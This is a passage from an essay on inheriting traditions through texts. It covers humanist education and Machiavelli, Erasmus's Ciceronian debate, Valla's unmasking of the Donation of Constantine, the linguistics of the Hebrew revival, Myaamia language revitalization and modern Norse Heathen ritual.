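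Borgia is enough to refute Patrizi's claim that a prince with enough examples before him is bound to become virtuous. He doesn't show that the education had no effect. To show that, a historian would need to compare princes who had it with similar princes who didn't, and the effect could be real and still hard to see. Suppose that 60 percent of princes became tyrants without a classical education and 50 percent with one. Among twenty of each, we would expect twelve tyrants and ten, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase. For a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent level, each group would have to contain about

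(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384 princes,

and Italy did not have that many.

The groups would also have to be alike in other ways, and Palmer gives a good reason to think they weren't. Many of the rulers who paid for ancient learning had recently seized power and needed to look legitimate. Putting a pediment on a palace and holding a parade of allegorical virtues could help such a ruler pass for a new Caesar. These families had more enemies than most and more experience of violence, so their sons might have turned out badly under any tutor. The size of the wars doesn't settle the matter, because cannon had improved and richer states could hire more mercenaries. A fairer test would compare members of one ruling family who grew up before it hired its first humanist with those who grew up after, and look at how they behaved when they stood to gain from treachery.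 Palmer gives telling examples but doesn't make this kind of comparison.

Her other main example is Guidobaldo da Montefeltro, the Duke of Urbino, who had the books, tried to live by them, and lost his city to Borgia's treachery. But if Guidobaldo was as virtuous as she says, he counts in favour of the education. His defeat is evidence about a different question, whether virtuous rulers win, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because the defeat didn't last. After Alexander VI died in 1503, Borgia lost his territories and was later killed in a skirmish in Spain. Guidobaldo recovered Urbino and ruled it until his own death in 1508.

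The reviewer of Hankins raises the more basic question of whether princes ever followed the humanists' advice or just liked owning the books. Some readers certainly followed the ancients, but in ways that the princes who paid for humanist learning had not intended. In 1476 three young Milanese assassinated their duke, and at least one of them had learned to admire the killers of tyrants from a humanist teacher, Cola Montano. Pietro Paolo Boscoli, a leader of the plot for which the Medici tortured Machiavelli, had taken Brutus, Caesar's assassin, as his model. On the night before his execution in 1513, he begged a friend to get Brutus out of his head so that he could die as a Christian.

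Boscoli is better evidence than any prince that reading can pass on a commitment. He died for his, and he could not give it up even when he wanted to. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes listed reading Greek and Roman histories among the most common causes of rebellion against kings. He exaggerated, but he had no reason to flatter the humanists. Ancient books seem to have changed what some readers thought worth dying for. The humanists had no reliable way to choose which readers would be changed, or which ancient value each would take to heart.

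### Machiavelli's casebook

Machiavelli had grown up reading Cicero and Livy and still loved them, but he had also watched the wars and, as a Florentine envoy, spent months at Borgia's side. When his family heard that Borgia had killed a number of the people with him at Senigallia, they waited anxiously to learn whether Machiavelli was among them. In Palmer's account, he concluded that people had been right to build libraries but had been misusing them, because reading about good men doesn't make the reader good. He thought a reader should instead take, say, five battles fought beside rivers, compare what each commander decided, and copy the decisions that worked.

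Petrarch wanted rulers to share the Romans' values, but Machiavelli's reader can learn from the Romans' decisions without inheriting any of their values. Machiavelli had values himself, and he seems to have cared more about Florence than about his own safety. But he couldn't have got that concern from his method of studying Roman decisions, which works equally well for Florence's enemies.

The method also has trouble accounting for luck. In a second interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Machiavelli is the most misunderstood thinker of all time*, Palmer explains that Machiavelli judged a decision by its most probable result before fortune intervened. Borgia told Machiavelli that he had prepared for everything that might happen when his father died, except that he would be dangerously ill himself at the time. Machiavelli therefore held that Borgia had made the right choices and that other princes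 should imitate them. This is sensible, since good decisions sometimes end badly, but if a defeat no longer counts against a decision, someone has to judge what would probably have happened, and a casebook of what did happen isn't enough to settle that. An admirer of Guidobaldo could use the same reasoning to say that the duke had acted rightly and was unlucky to have the neighbour he did.

The libraries came to serve readers Petrarch had not had in mind. Palmer estimates that when Poggio found Lucretius's poem in 1417, about two dozen people in the world could read it. Printers published thirty editions before 1600, enough for perhaps 30,000 readers, and added notes and glossaries for those with less Latin. Medical students could now read that the world consists of atoms and wonder whether disease worked in the same way. On her account, later readers such as Francis Bacon treated nature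 as Machiavelli had treated history, as a collection of cases to compare, and this led over centuries to vaccines and a cure for plague, the disease that killed Petrarch's friends. Petrarch had aimed at a world that shared his values, but the one he helped to make does not.

There is better evidence for the early links in this chain than for the later ones. The physician Girolamo Fracastoro proposed in 1546 that contagious diseases spread through tiny "seeds", a word Lucretius had used for atoms, but doctors did not generally accept that germs cause disease until the nineteenth century. Palmer's interviewer objected that one could tell a dozen other stories about where science came from. She answered that several causes worked together, and that new ideas need a stock of books as a forest needs topsoil. That claim is more modest and more believable. It also fits a pattern in which readers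 take up a text's ideas more readily than its commitments. A student in 1580 could use Lucretius's atoms while rejecting what Lucretius most wanted to teach, that the gods take no interest in us and death is nothing to fear.

### Nothing but Cicero's words

The humanists had more success with Latin prose than with princes, and this led them to argue about what it means to imitate a writer. In the late fifteenth century Angelo Poliziano, a Florentine poet and scholar, scolded his younger colleague Paolo Cortesi for imitating only Cicero. He thought people who did this were apes. If someone complained that he didn't write like Cicero, he would answer that he wasn't Cicero. Cortesi replied that he wanted to resemble Cicero as a son resembles his father, not as an ape resembles a man, since a son has his father's face and walk but also something of his own.

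Erasmus of Rotterdam, the most widely read scholar in northern Europe, satirized the quarrel in *The Ciceronian* (1528). Its hero, Nosoponus, reads only Cicero and will not use a word, or even a particular form of a verb, that he cannot find there. He has compiled enormous indexes to check. He writes only at night, to avoid distraction, and a single sentence takes him all night. A letter asking a friend to return some books would take weeks, and he usually gives up on such letters.

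Nosoponus would use one verb fewer if Cicero had, so nobody could accuse him of inventing a tradition. But he fails the practice test completely, because Cicero could dictate a letter over dinner and Nosoponus cannot. His Latin depends closely on the past but is still only a copy, like the chief's costume at the Hawaiian airport. Patrizi told of the ancient city of Massilia, which executed criminals with the same sword from its founding until the blade rusted through, and Nosoponus treats Latin in much the same way.

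His friend Bulephorus, who speaks for Erasmus, argues that good style suits the time, the place and the audience. Cicero suited his speech to Roman senators and Roman affairs, but the senators, their religion and their laws have gone, so a man who now uses only Cicero's words fails to do what Cicero did. Art and Popular Culture, an online encyclopedia, says that purists had to call God "Jupiter Maximus" and Jesus "Apollo" because Cicero had no words for Christian ideas. Erasmus says that Cicero would have adapted his language if he had become a Christian. Erasmus also says that a writer should digest what he reads, so that it seems to spring "from our own mental processes" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desiderius Erasmus*).

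The Ciceronians had a reasonable argument, though the comedy makes it hard to see. Like the modern Latin poet, they had no Roman to consult, and a writer who borrowed freely from six centuries of Latin might mix the equivalents of Chaucer and a modern newspaper without noticing. A single good author at least provides a consistent sample. The scholar J. C. Scaliger attacked Erasmus in orations of 1531 and 1537. According to the bookseller Lavoisier's description of a modern edition, they include rhetorical, aesthetic, philosophical and religious arguments. Erasmus's test also has a weakness, because Cicero can't contradict anyone who claims to know what he would say today. Erasmus was sure that Cicero would sound like a Christian, but his own belief that the purpose of all eloquence was to celebrate Christ did not come from Cicero.

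Still, events showed that Erasmus was right about the practice. People who wrote Latin as he recommended used it for letters, treaties, theology and astronomy for another two centuries. They coined words when they needed them, as Cicero had done when he put Greek philosophy into Latin. They only partly met the commitment test. They felt bound by Roman grammar and Roman ideas of what was fitting, but their deepest loyalties were to Christianity, which had replaced Cicero's religion. Petrarch had known this about himself, and dated his first letter to Cicero by the year of "that God whom you never knew".

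### Six hundred ways to say thank you

Erasmus also taught the fluency that Nosoponus lacks. His textbook *De copia* (1512), roughly "On Abundance", trains schoolboys to say one thing in many ways. He takes a plain sentence, *tuae litterae me magnopere delectarunt*, "your letter delighted me very much", and rewrites it well over a hundred times. He first swaps words, so that the letter becomes an epistle or a page, "delighted" becomes "cheered" or "refreshed", and "very much" becomes "wonderfully". Then he changes the construction, so that the reader takes pleasure from the letter, or has never received anything more welcome. Later versions use comparisons, such as one to honey.

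A boy who knows five ways to express each of four parts (the letter, the reader, the delight and its degree) can write 5⁴, or 625, sentences without changing the construction. The second half of the book applies the same method to subject matter. Starting from "he lost everything through luxury", the pupil works out everything a rich young man might own and every way he might waste it, which gives him enough detail to fill a page.

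Hannah Katznelson's essay *Methodical banality* (2025), quoted at length in (Roughly) Daily's *When I use a word*, compares this training to a language model, since both can produce good letters quickly, at any length and on any topic. She thinks that François Rabelais, the French novelist and a contemporary of Erasmus, already saw the method as a kind of automatic writing and feared that it would ruin language as a tool for moral and political life. A scene in Rabelais's *Third Book* (1546) fits her reading. Panurge, who is deep in debt, gives a long and brilliant speech in praise of debt, claiming that the whole universe depends on it. Pantagruel replies that Panurge could go on until Whitsun without persuading him. Markus Gottschling, who works on rhetoric at Tübingen, also counts Erasmus's abundance among the precursors of text generation, along with Aristotle's lists of standard arguments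 and the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull's system for combining concepts.

The comparison fits the drill better than the education around it. Most of those 625 sentences would be wrong for any given letter. "Your page refreshed me wonderfully" won't do for a letter announcing a death. Erasmus expected the pupil to learn which sentences suit which occasion, and he defended that kind of fitness in *The Ciceronian*. A language model does more than swap synonyms, because its predictions depend on context that the bare drill leaves out, such as an earlier mention of a death.

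A language model may lack an occasion, a real situation that calls for the letter. Katznelson had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write the letter that Nosoponus was struggling with. In the cheerful note it produced, he says that he has just realised he never got his books back, and that there is no rush. Nosoponus had not just realised this, and nothing in GPT-4's input ruled out his needing the books the next morning. The note includes "no rush" because people often put it in such letters. A schoolboy who had just studied *De copia* might have written it for the same reason, but he would have had to manage without the books when they didn't come, and that might have taught him to choose differently.

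### The emperor's satraps

For centuries the popes had held a document in which the emperor Constantine thanked Pope Sylvester for curing his leprosy by giving him and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Church lawyers included this Donation of Constantine in their standard collection of church law. Dante thought the gift a disaster but did not doubt that Constantine had made it.

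Lorenzo Valla, a humanist from Rome, showed in 1440 that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. He argued that emperors don't give away half their empire, and that no coin or historian recorded a pope ever ruling it. He also found anachronisms in the text. In it, Constantine consults his "satraps", and Valla asked who had ever heard of satraps in the councils of the Romans. It describes a diadem as a crown of gold and jewels, but Valla said that in Constantine's day it was a band of cloth. It names Constantinople as the seat of a patriarch when the city was still called Byzantium. Valla also said that no educated person of Constantine's time wrote such bad Latin. Historians now generally date the forgery to the eighth century.

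The clerks who had accepted the document learned Latin through an unbroken chain of teaching that went back to Rome, which was part of the reason they missed the forgery. Latin had changed along the way, so the language of an eighth-century forger sounded normal to them. Valla had learned his standards from ancient books and could better judge how fourth-century Latin should sound. This reverses MacIntyre's story, since the people with the unbroken practice had lost the sense of their words without noticing, and a reader of old texts corrected them.

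On the content test, a text-based heir can beat a lineage, at least when he has plenty of dated texts to compare. Valla, however, had a motive to look hard, because he worked for Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting a rival backed by the pope for control of Naples. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, had also already concluded in 1433 that the document was spurious, mainly because he couldn't find the gift in early records. Valla's evidence from the style of the Latin made the case much stronger.

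Erasmus found a manuscript of Valla's notes on the New Testament and went on to edit the Greek text himself in 1516. He left out a clause from the First Epistle of John that theologians used as a proof of the Trinity, because he had not found it in any Greek manuscript or in the early Church Fathers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics questioned his standing as well as his reasoning. They said that scripture belonged to trained theologians and that Erasmus had got his doctorate at Turin without the usual residence or examinations. He replied that finding out what a text says is a job for people who know the language.

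Erasmus didn't win outright. After someone produced a Greek manuscript that contained the clause, he printed the clause in his third edition in 1522, but added in a note that he suspected a scribe had altered the Greek to match the Latin.

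## Linguistic evidence from the revival of Hebrew

The humanists learned Latin at school, and hardly anyone raised a child in it. The father of the essayist Michel de Montaigne (born 1533) was an exception. He had the boy's tutor and servants speak to him only in Latin, and Montaigne spoke it fluently until he went to school, then lost the habit. In Palestine around 1900, by contrast, children who learned Hebrew at school spoke it to one another and at home, and later raised their own children in it. Linguists can therefore compare the Hebrew of the books with the Hebrew that native speakers developed from it.

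### Nobody's mother tongue

Hebrew was already in use before Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who is popularly said to have revived it in his own home after it had been dead for nearly two thousand years. It had lost most of its native speakers by about AD 200, although Moyal, in a 2025 history of the language, says that it survived in small pockets for a few centuries more. But Jews still used it for prayer, study and business letters, and sometimes spoke it. Izre'el (2003), in *The Emergence of Spoken Israeli Hebrew*, explains that Jews from distant countries who met in Palestine had no other language in common. Doron (2016), in the introduction to a collection on Hebrew syntax, puts the Jewish population of Palestine in the late nineteenth century at about 40,000. Each community spoke Arabic, Judeo-Spanish or Yiddish among its own members and Hebrew with the others.

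A few records of this spoken Hebrew survive. The German traveller Arnold von Harff wrote down some phrases in the fifteenth century, including a "good morning" with the adjective first, as in German, though Hebrew adjectives follow the noun. In an interview, Izre'el says that another phrase invites a lady to bed, and doubts that any prostitute in Jerusalem knew Hebrew. Two London textbooks, dated 1837 and 1838, teach the reader to ask after someone's family and to say that it is very hot today.

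Ben-Yehuda knew before he emigrated that some people spoke Hebrew, because he had practised it in Paris with visitors from Palestine. When he arrived, he was delighted to find a coachman he could talk to in Hebrew. *Hebrew wasn't spoken for 2,000 years. Here's how it was revived* (Yang, 2023) quotes the historian Cecil Roth, whose summary is about right: "Before Ben‑Yehuda, Jews could speak Hebrew; after him, they did."

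The revivers therefore had more than written texts to work from, though perhaps not much more for everyday purposes. Nobody had raised children in the Hebrew that travellers spoke, and Izre'el supposes that it was a reduced language, suited to trade and greetings.

### From the classroom to the kitchen

Ben-Yehuda and his wife raised their son Itamar in Hebrew and showed that a child could grow up in the language, but one household can't keep a language going. Izre'el calls it a myth that Ben-Yehuda revived Hebrew alone, and cites the novelist S. Y. Agnon, who said that people look for a hero "and we give them one". Spoken Hebrew began to spread quickly only in the first decade of the twentieth century, largely through schools, after a new wave of immigrants had arrived.

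According to Doron, the first Hebrew-language kindergarten in Palestine opened in Rishon LeZion in 1898. In 1914, the Technion, an engineering college in Haifa, committed to Hebrew after a year-long fight over its trustees' decision to teach in German. The Hebrew University in Jerusalem has taught in Hebrew since it opened in 1925.

The teachers knew Hebrew mainly from reading, and even the best did not speak it fluently. In one anecdote, the poet Hayim Nahman Bialik complains in Yiddish that Yiddish speaks itself, whereas one has to speak Hebrew. The pupils used Hebrew in class, then with one another at recess, and then at home, where many taught it to their parents. Soloveitchik's haredim followed books over their parents' habits, whereas here the children overruled their parents. Izre'el suspects that most of the immigrants had never understood much written Hebrew beyond basic prayers,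 so the parents often had little knowledge with which to correct their children.

Teachers also lacked words for ordinary household tasks, and textbooks from around 1900 differ on the simplest terms. Ben-Yehuda, the Hebrew Language Committee he founded in 1889, and newspaper writers coined the missing words, often from old material. Moyal's examples are *glida*, "ice cream", from a rabbinic root for freezing, and *tapuz*, "orange", a contraction of *tapuah zahav*, "golden apple".

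Moyal estimates that Hebrew had about fifty speakers in 1900. This can only be a count of people who used it as their everyday language, since far more could hold a conversation in it. By 1916–18, according to figures Izre'el cites, more than 75 percent of the young people in the new Jewish settlements used Hebrew as their only or main language. That figure includes children who had learned it at school and excludes the old religious communities. For 2024, Moyal estimates about nine million speakers, many of whom learned Hebrew as a second language.

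### Heirs of Isaiah or of their grandmothers

Most Israelis, and many linguists, regard Modern Hebrew as the latest stage of Hebrew. Much of its basic vocabulary and most of its inflection are ancient. Jews never stopped writing Hebrew, so comparing the modern language only with the Bible exaggerates the break. For example, "my grandfather" is one word in older Hebrew, *savi*, while Israelis say *saba sheli*, "grandfather of me". In *A New Vision for Israeli Hebrew*, Zuckermann (2006) uses this pair to show that Israelis have a grammar of their own. But Moyal notes that *shel*, "of", was already the most common way to express possession in rabbinic Hebrew, long before anyone in Palestine spoke Yiddish.

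A resemblance between old and new Hebrew can mislead too. Reshef shows in *Historical Continuity in the Emergence of Modern Hebrew* that as modern Hebrew became standardized, speakers often gave up foreign-influenced habits of the first speakers. A classical form in common use today may therefore be a later correction rather than a survival. Conversely, some features of casual speech that look like accidents of the revival already occur in Hebrew that Jews wrote before it.

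Zuckermann argues for *hybridity*, meaning that the revivers mixed Hebrew with their mother tongues. He considers Hebrew and Yiddish both primary contributors, with smaller contributions from Russian, Polish, Arabic and other languages. He attributes the strong influence of Yiddish to his "Founder Principle". Yiddish was the mother tongue of most of the revivers and first pioneers, and the basic grammar had already set by the time later immigrants arrived. He says that if the revivers had been Arabic-speaking Jews from Morocco, the language would have been totally different and much more Semitic.

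Zuckermann adds a "Congruence Principle", which holds that a feature is more likely to survive if more than one of the contributing languages has it. Genesis opens with the verb before its subject ("In the beginning created God"), but Israelis usually put the subject first. Speakers of most European languages do so too, and writers of Mishnaic Hebrew, the Hebrew of around AD 200, could do it for emphasis. He thinks both sources may have contributed. He imagines a language that is 40 percent Hebrew and 40 percent Yiddish, with six smaller shares that bring the total to 127 percent. The total exceeds 100 because a feature with two sources counts twice. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

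The linguist Paul Wexler goes further and describes Modern Hebrew as Yiddish with its words replaced by Hebrew ones. Izre'el thinks this goes too far, because speakers have kept so many of the older features. He compares the revival with the birth of creoles, full languages that children develop from limited input, often a simplified contact language called a pidgin. He once called Israeli Hebrew a creole, but now claims only that it arose through related processes.

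Doron explains the changes by ordinary language contact and language acquisition. The first speakers learned Hebrew as a second language and carried over patterns from their first. Their children had only this inconsistent Hebrew to learn from, and sometimes settled on a pattern found neither in their parents' speech nor in biblical Hebrew. *Language contact and the development of modern Hebrew* reports that scholars traced twenty-four new constructions to earlier stages of Hebrew. They attributed the changes in these constructions to the first learners' native languages, and then to reworking by the first native speakers.

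Doron argues that many new constructions grew out of old Hebrew ones, which shouldn't have happened if the old language had supplied only words. This is a good argument against Wexler but a weak one against Zuckermann, whose Congruence Principle also gives reason to expect Hebrew precursors. Jews had written Hebrew for almost three thousand years under the influence of Aramaic, Arabic and Yiddish, so a scholar who searches long enough can find precursors for many constructions. It therefore matters whether a precursor was common in the books the revivers read.

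### Two letters and one sound

Ancient Hebrew speakers distinguished *ḥ*, a strong breath made deep in the throat, from *kh*, the sound at the end of Scottish *loch*. Hebrew spelling still has a letter for each, het and khaf, but most Israelis pronounce both as *kh*. They have also mostly lost the throat consonant written with the letter ayin, so *im*, "if", and *im*, "with", which ancient speakers began differently, now sound the same.

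Zuckermann's explanation is the obvious one, that Yiddish speakers didn't have these consonants. The revivers wanted to pronounce Hebrew as a Semitic language, as Arabs pronounce Arabic, but couldn't shed their own accents. Defenders of continuity can reply that speakers of rabbinic Hebrew had already weakened their throat consonants, and the linguist Gideon Goldenberg traces the modern pronunciation to developments within Hebrew. Zuckermann doubts that a language without native speakers can undergo ordinary sound change. A better reason to doubt Goldenberg is that older Yemenite Jews, whose communities spoke Arabic, still pronounce both consonants. We would expect a change within Hebrew to have affected their speech too.

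The timing is a bigger problem for Zuckermann. Izre'el cites a study by Shelomo Morag, who argued that the early spoken blend included features of Sephardi pronunciation, which declined only after European Jews arrived in large numbers under British rule (1917–48). If these features included the throat consonants, then later immigrants were still shaping the language at a time when, according to the Founder Principle, its basics were already fixed. Yiddish or another European language would still be the source, but the number of speakers would explain more than who arrived first.

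Only the first step of Doron's account is needed here, in which learners carry over a habit from their mother tongue. It's still puzzling that the children didn't learn the consonants from someone else. They could see from the spelling that two sounds existed, though not how to make them, and plenty of Arabs and Middle Eastern Jews could have demonstrated. Prestige may partly explain this. Zuckermann recounts that the linguist Haim Blanc took his young daughter to an Israeli production of *My Fair Lady*, in which Professor Higgins teaches Eliza to roll her *r*. The girl asked her father why Higgins wanted Eliza to talk "like our cleaning lady". Language guardians recommend the rolled *r*, but it was typical of Sephardi Jews, who tended to be poorer.

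### How to neutralise someone

Hebrew speakers make most verbs by fitting a root, usually three consonants, into a pattern of vowels. The root *k-t-v*, which has to do with writing, gives *katav*, "he wrote", in one pattern and *kitev*, "he copied someone in", in another. With *sh-* in front it becomes *shikhtev*, "he rewrote". In his interview, Izre'el describes how speakers take the consonants *n-t-r-l* from the foreign word "neutral" and put them in the same pattern as *kitev* to get *nitrel*, "he neutralised". He also says that when he asks his students to make a verb from *pe*, "mouth", which has only one consonant, they do it automatically.

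The strongest evidence for continuity is in Hebrew's word forms. Izre'el repeats the French linguist Antoine Meillet's view that word forms are the last part of a language to change, and adds that they have hardly changed in Modern Hebrew. Zuckermann agrees that the forms are mainly Semitic, but says speakers follow European languages in which patterns they extend to new verbs and what they mean by them. The verb *nitrel* ("neutralized") fits both views, since its form is ancient and its meaning is that of the European word.

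New meanings seem a weak reason for saying that the verbs have a second parent language. Joshua Blau, a scholar of Arabic and Hebrew, pointed out that European languages have influenced modern literary Arabic in a similar way. Zuckermann answers that literary Arabic is nobody's mother tongue. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that a verb stops being Hebrew when its speakers have a European verb in mind.

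The verb system has changed in other ways, some of them very old. Biblical writers could add a prefix to *yikanes*, "he will enter", to make *vayikanes*, "and he entered". Rabbinic writers had already dropped this form, so its absence from Israeli speech can't be due to Yiddish or the first Hebrew-speaking children. A newer change is *ani yavi* for "I will bring", instead of the textbook form *ani avi*. Speakers have extended the "he" form to "I", a kind of levelling that children everywhere do, and it doesn't look particularly Yiddish.

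### "There is to me the book"

Hebrew has no verb meaning "to have". Since biblical times, people using Hebrew have said "there is to me a book", with the book as the grammatical subject. Israelis still do, but when they mean a particular book they usually say *yesh li et ha-sefer*, "there is to me the book", with *et* before "the book". *Et* marks a direct object, so they are treating the book as an object instead of the subject.

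Doron summarises an explanation by the linguist Moshe Taube. When speakers of Slavic languages say that someone does *not* have a thing, they put the word for that thing in a special form, the genitive. Yiddish speakers, who lived among Slavs, copied this into their own negative sentences. They had no suitable genitive, so they used the accusative, the form for direct objects. When they learned Hebrew, negative sentences seemed to need an object marker, but positive ones didn't. They resolved this conflict by using the object marker *et* in both.

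The sentence's frame is biblical, as the continuity account predicts, and the marking of the thing possessed came through Yiddish, as Zuckermann's account predicts. But neither language had the full pattern. Ancient Hebrew speakers treated the thing possessed as a subject, and Yiddish speakers marked it only in negative sentences. Somebody had to make the rule general, and of the three accounts, only Doron's clearly includes that step. The dates are a problem for a simple version of her account, though. People were already using the construction before 1911, when Hebrew had practically no native speakers, so second-language learners must have done what she mostly expects of native children. She suggests that many of these learners were themselves young enough to rework a grammar.

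### Evidence in old exercise books

Zuckermann complains that nobody has made a comprehensive study of the early settlers' unedited diaries and private letters, or of the minutes of the first collective farms. These could help settle the matter. If Taube is right, the stray *et* in early letters should appear first, or at least more often, in negative sentences. Children's spelling could show when the throat consonants were lost, because a child who writes khaf for het probably can't hear the difference. If such mistakes were already common before 1917 among children whose parents spoke Arabic, the founders' influence was as strong as Zuckermann says, but if they became common only in the 1930s, numbers mattered more.

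Izre'el recommends reading the early grammarians for the same purpose, since a complaint about a mistake is evidence that people were making it. Recordings would be better evidence. Einat Gonen studies early recordings in *Language change, prescriptive language, and spontaneous speech in Modern Hebrew* (2019), and she helped assemble a collection of Hebrew speech recorded in the 1960s. Those recordings are late, but a speaker who was seventy in 1965 would have been a child in the 1890s. Gonen's study appeared in *Language Contact, Continuity and Change in the Genesis of Modern Hebrew* (2019), where Doron, Rappaport Hovav and colleagues remark that linguists had not yet studied the revival systematically.

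To test the Congruence Principle, a linguist would have to list the features that only Hebrew had, those that only Yiddish had and those that both had, including features that disappeared, and then compare how often each kind survived. Picking out surviving features and finding two sources for each is not enough, because that method will always seem to confirm the principle.

The researchers mostly agree on which parts of the revived language are Semitic, though no letter or recording will show whether it deserves the name "Hebrew". Izre'el, who classes the language as Semitic, expects its vocabulary and word forms to come from the old texts and its sounds, meanings and sentence structure to come from Europe. Zuckermann, who does not class it as Semitic, largely agrees about these origins.

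### A prophet in Tel Aviv

Israelis do reasonably well on the content test, but less well than they tend to think. They hear Jeremiah's phrase for a "pleasant child" as "playboy", and take Isaiah's line about children coming to the mouth of the womb to mean that the children have reached a crisis. Zuckermann, who collected these misreadings in interviews with native speakers, thinks Israelis can read the Bible mainly because they study it at school for eleven years. He calls them the worst students in advanced biblical studies, but gives no figures. English speakers make the same kind of mistake when Shakespeare uses "presently" to mean "at once". Fluency can hide a change of meaning, as it did for the church lawyers who found nothing odd in the Latin of Constantine's Donation.

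Judged by practice, Israeli Hebrew speakers have mastered their language as well as anyone could. They quarrel, joke and do physics in it, and they can form verbs from words that did not exist in biblical times. However, much of their pronunciation and sentence structure differs from that of ancient speakers, so the practice they have mastered is partly new.

Modern Hebrew was shaped by both Hebrew and Yiddish, which reached its revivers in different ways. Hebrew came to them through a long line of teachers, readers and people at prayer, though not through an unbroken line of native speakers. Yiddish had passed from mother to child. Many revivers despised Yiddish as the language of exile and wanted to be rid of it, yet they handed on much of its sound and intonation, while they had to work hard for the Hebrew they wanted. This closely fits Sperber and Claidière's point that learners fill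 gaps from what is already in their heads. Consonants, word forms and vocabulary, which the books recorded in detail, survived best. The books recorded hardly any intonation, so the revivers used the intonation of Yiddish.

The revivers were clearly committed, since they gave up languages they spoke well for one they spoke badly. It is harder to say what commitment would mean for a child who never had a choice. Politicians still try to hold Israelis to the old rules. Yossi Sarid, a former minister, called *eser shekel*, the everyday way of saying "ten shekels", monstrous because both the numeral and the noun break the rules of classical grammar. Most speakers still say it. *The Double Standard* (2022) traces how the casual speech of the native-born came to be valued in its own right, partly through a newspaper column that Dahn Ben Amotz wrote in the 1950s. Agnon, who grew up with Yiddish,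 wrote that a man's wife "died on him" to mean that the man was a widower, while the younger novelist Etgar Keret uses the same words to mean that she adores him. Keret is a native speaker, so he doesn't need the rabbis' usage to justify his own.

### Thirty years of silence

The Miami, a Native American people whose homeland was around Indiana, came closer to having only texts to work from. The last speakers of their language, Myaamia, had died by the early 1960s. Daryl Baldwin, who was born at about that time, found typed word lists among his late grandfather's belongings. In Humanities' *Family, Tribe, and the Revitalization of the Myaamia Language* (2024), he recalls asking in the Miami communities of Indiana and Oklahoma in the early 1990s and learning that no speakers were left. Some elders alive in the 1970s had known some of the language, but nobody is sure how much. Families had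 also kept ancestral names, though Baldwin's family had mostly forgotten what theirs meant.

The linguist David Costa had meanwhile found far more documents than his colleagues thought existed. According to Belt Magazine, they include dictionaries that French Jesuits compiled in the late 1600s, but no sound recordings. Making the documents usable is slow work. *From the Archives* (2025), a post on the Myaamia community blog Aacimotaatiiyankwi, describes how a transcriber types out the old handwriting, a translator puts the French into English, and linguists work out meanings and grammar. Linguists and community members then decide together how to use the words today. By October 2024 the database held more than 100,000 words and phrases. Costa had earlier told Smithsonian Magazine, after thirty years on the project, that he expected it to take another thirty or forty.

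Costa had to reconstruct the language's sound system and the way its words are built. A Frenchman who couldn't hear a distinction was unlikely to write it down, so even a faithful reading of his dictionary can give the wrong pronunciation. Scholars can compare one recorder with another, as Hunayn compared manuscripts, and can look at related languages that still have speakers. But the result is still an inference, and no native speaker can correct it. Researchers have given language models a loosely similar task, using a grammar book instead of an archive.

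Baldwin and his wife started with words used around the house. The World's *How the Miami Tribe got its language back* (2016) describes the labels they taped to walls and kitchen counters. They learned alongside their children, one topic at a time, and when a child slipped into English they asked *taaniši iilweenki*, "How is that said?" This worked better at home than in evening classes, where Baldwin couldn't control which language people spoke afterwards. Settlers in Palestine needed Hebrew to talk to neighbours from other countries, but Miami families already share English, so they have to want Myaamia for its own sake.

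Zuckermann thinks a hybrid is the best that any revival can hope for, so he would expect English to influence whatever English-speaking revivalists end up speaking. He also mentions Māori, which is evidently changing in a similar way even though it never lost its native speakers. Younger speakers are dropping a typical Polynesian construction, and some elders complain that they can't understand the younger speakers.

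One outside measure of success is the graduation rate among tribal members at Miami University in Ohio, which The Language Conservancy says has risen 33 percent since the language programme began. That is encouraging, but the company of other tribal members or the support of a centre with twenty staff might explain the rise. Aacimotaatiiyankwi says that the true measure is the sound of the language in the community. Baldwin writes of grandchildren who have never known a time when nobody spoke it, though he doesn't claim that they are native speakers.

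By the practice test, Myaamia is where Hebrew was in the 1880s, spoken in a few households and missing many words. Baldwin has a much stronger claim to lineage than the Latin poet, because he has both descent and the recognition of a surviving people, whose tribal government directs the centre he runs. He believes that even a little of the language can shape a child's sense of who she is as a Myaamia person, which could be true even if she speaks it with English vowels.

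## Fieldwork and surveys of reconstructed pagan religions

Modern Heathens, who honour Odin, Thor and Freyja, have to rely mostly on Christians who wrote long after Norse worship had ended. The Frenchmen who wrote down the language of Baldwin's ancestors had talked to them, but nobody made a comparable record of Norse worship while people still practised it.

### A manual for poets

Snorri Sturluson, a politician and historian in thirteenth-century Iceland, wrote a prose *Edda* to teach the craft of verse. Norse poets used riddling phrases that depended on myths. They could call gold "Sif's hair" because Loki cut off the hair of Sif, Thor's wife, and had to replace it with gold. In *Norse Revival* (2016), von Schnurbein explains that Snorri feared Christian poets and their audiences would lose the stories behind such phrases. The other *Edda*, a collection of anonymous poems about gods and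 heroes, survives mainly in one Icelandic manuscript from the same century.

Like Baghdad's customers, the Icelanders kept what they had a use for. A poet needed to know that Thor fished for the world serpent with an ox's head as bait, but not what a farmer said when he sacrificed an ox to Thor. A Heathen who knows both *Eddas* well can pass the content test on the stories, at least in their thirteenth-century form. Older evidence confirms a few of them. An eleventh-century runestone at Altuna in Sweden shows the fishing trip, including Thor's foot going through the bottom of the boat, as it does in Snorri's version.

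The record of worship is much poorer. Ibn Fadlan, an envoy from Baghdad, watched traders who were probably Scandinavian burn a dead chief on the Volga in 922, but he needed an interpreter. In the 1070s Adam of Bremen, a German churchman, described the sacrifices at Uppsala from other people's accounts. Place names help a little. Odense in Denmark means "Odin's sanctuary", so people presumably worshipped Odin there, but the name doesn't show how.

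### Mead without blood

The main Heathen rite is called the *blót*, an old word for sacrifice. Snorri gives the fullest description of it in his history of the Norwegian kings, written in about 1230. He says that tenth-century farmers gathered at Lade, near Trondheim, and killed horses and other animals. They used twigs to sprinkle the blood on the altars, the temple walls and one another, and boiled the meat over fires on the temple floor. The chieftain blessed the cups, and the farmers drank first to Odin for the king's victory, then to Njord and Frey for good harvests and peace, and then to their dead kinsmen.

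At a typical modern blót, people stand in a circle outdoors. The leader may open with the "Hammer ritual", which hallows the four directions in turn, and then invites the gods. The participants pass around a horn of mead, each person makes a toast, and the leader pours some of the mead on the ground. A meal usually follows.

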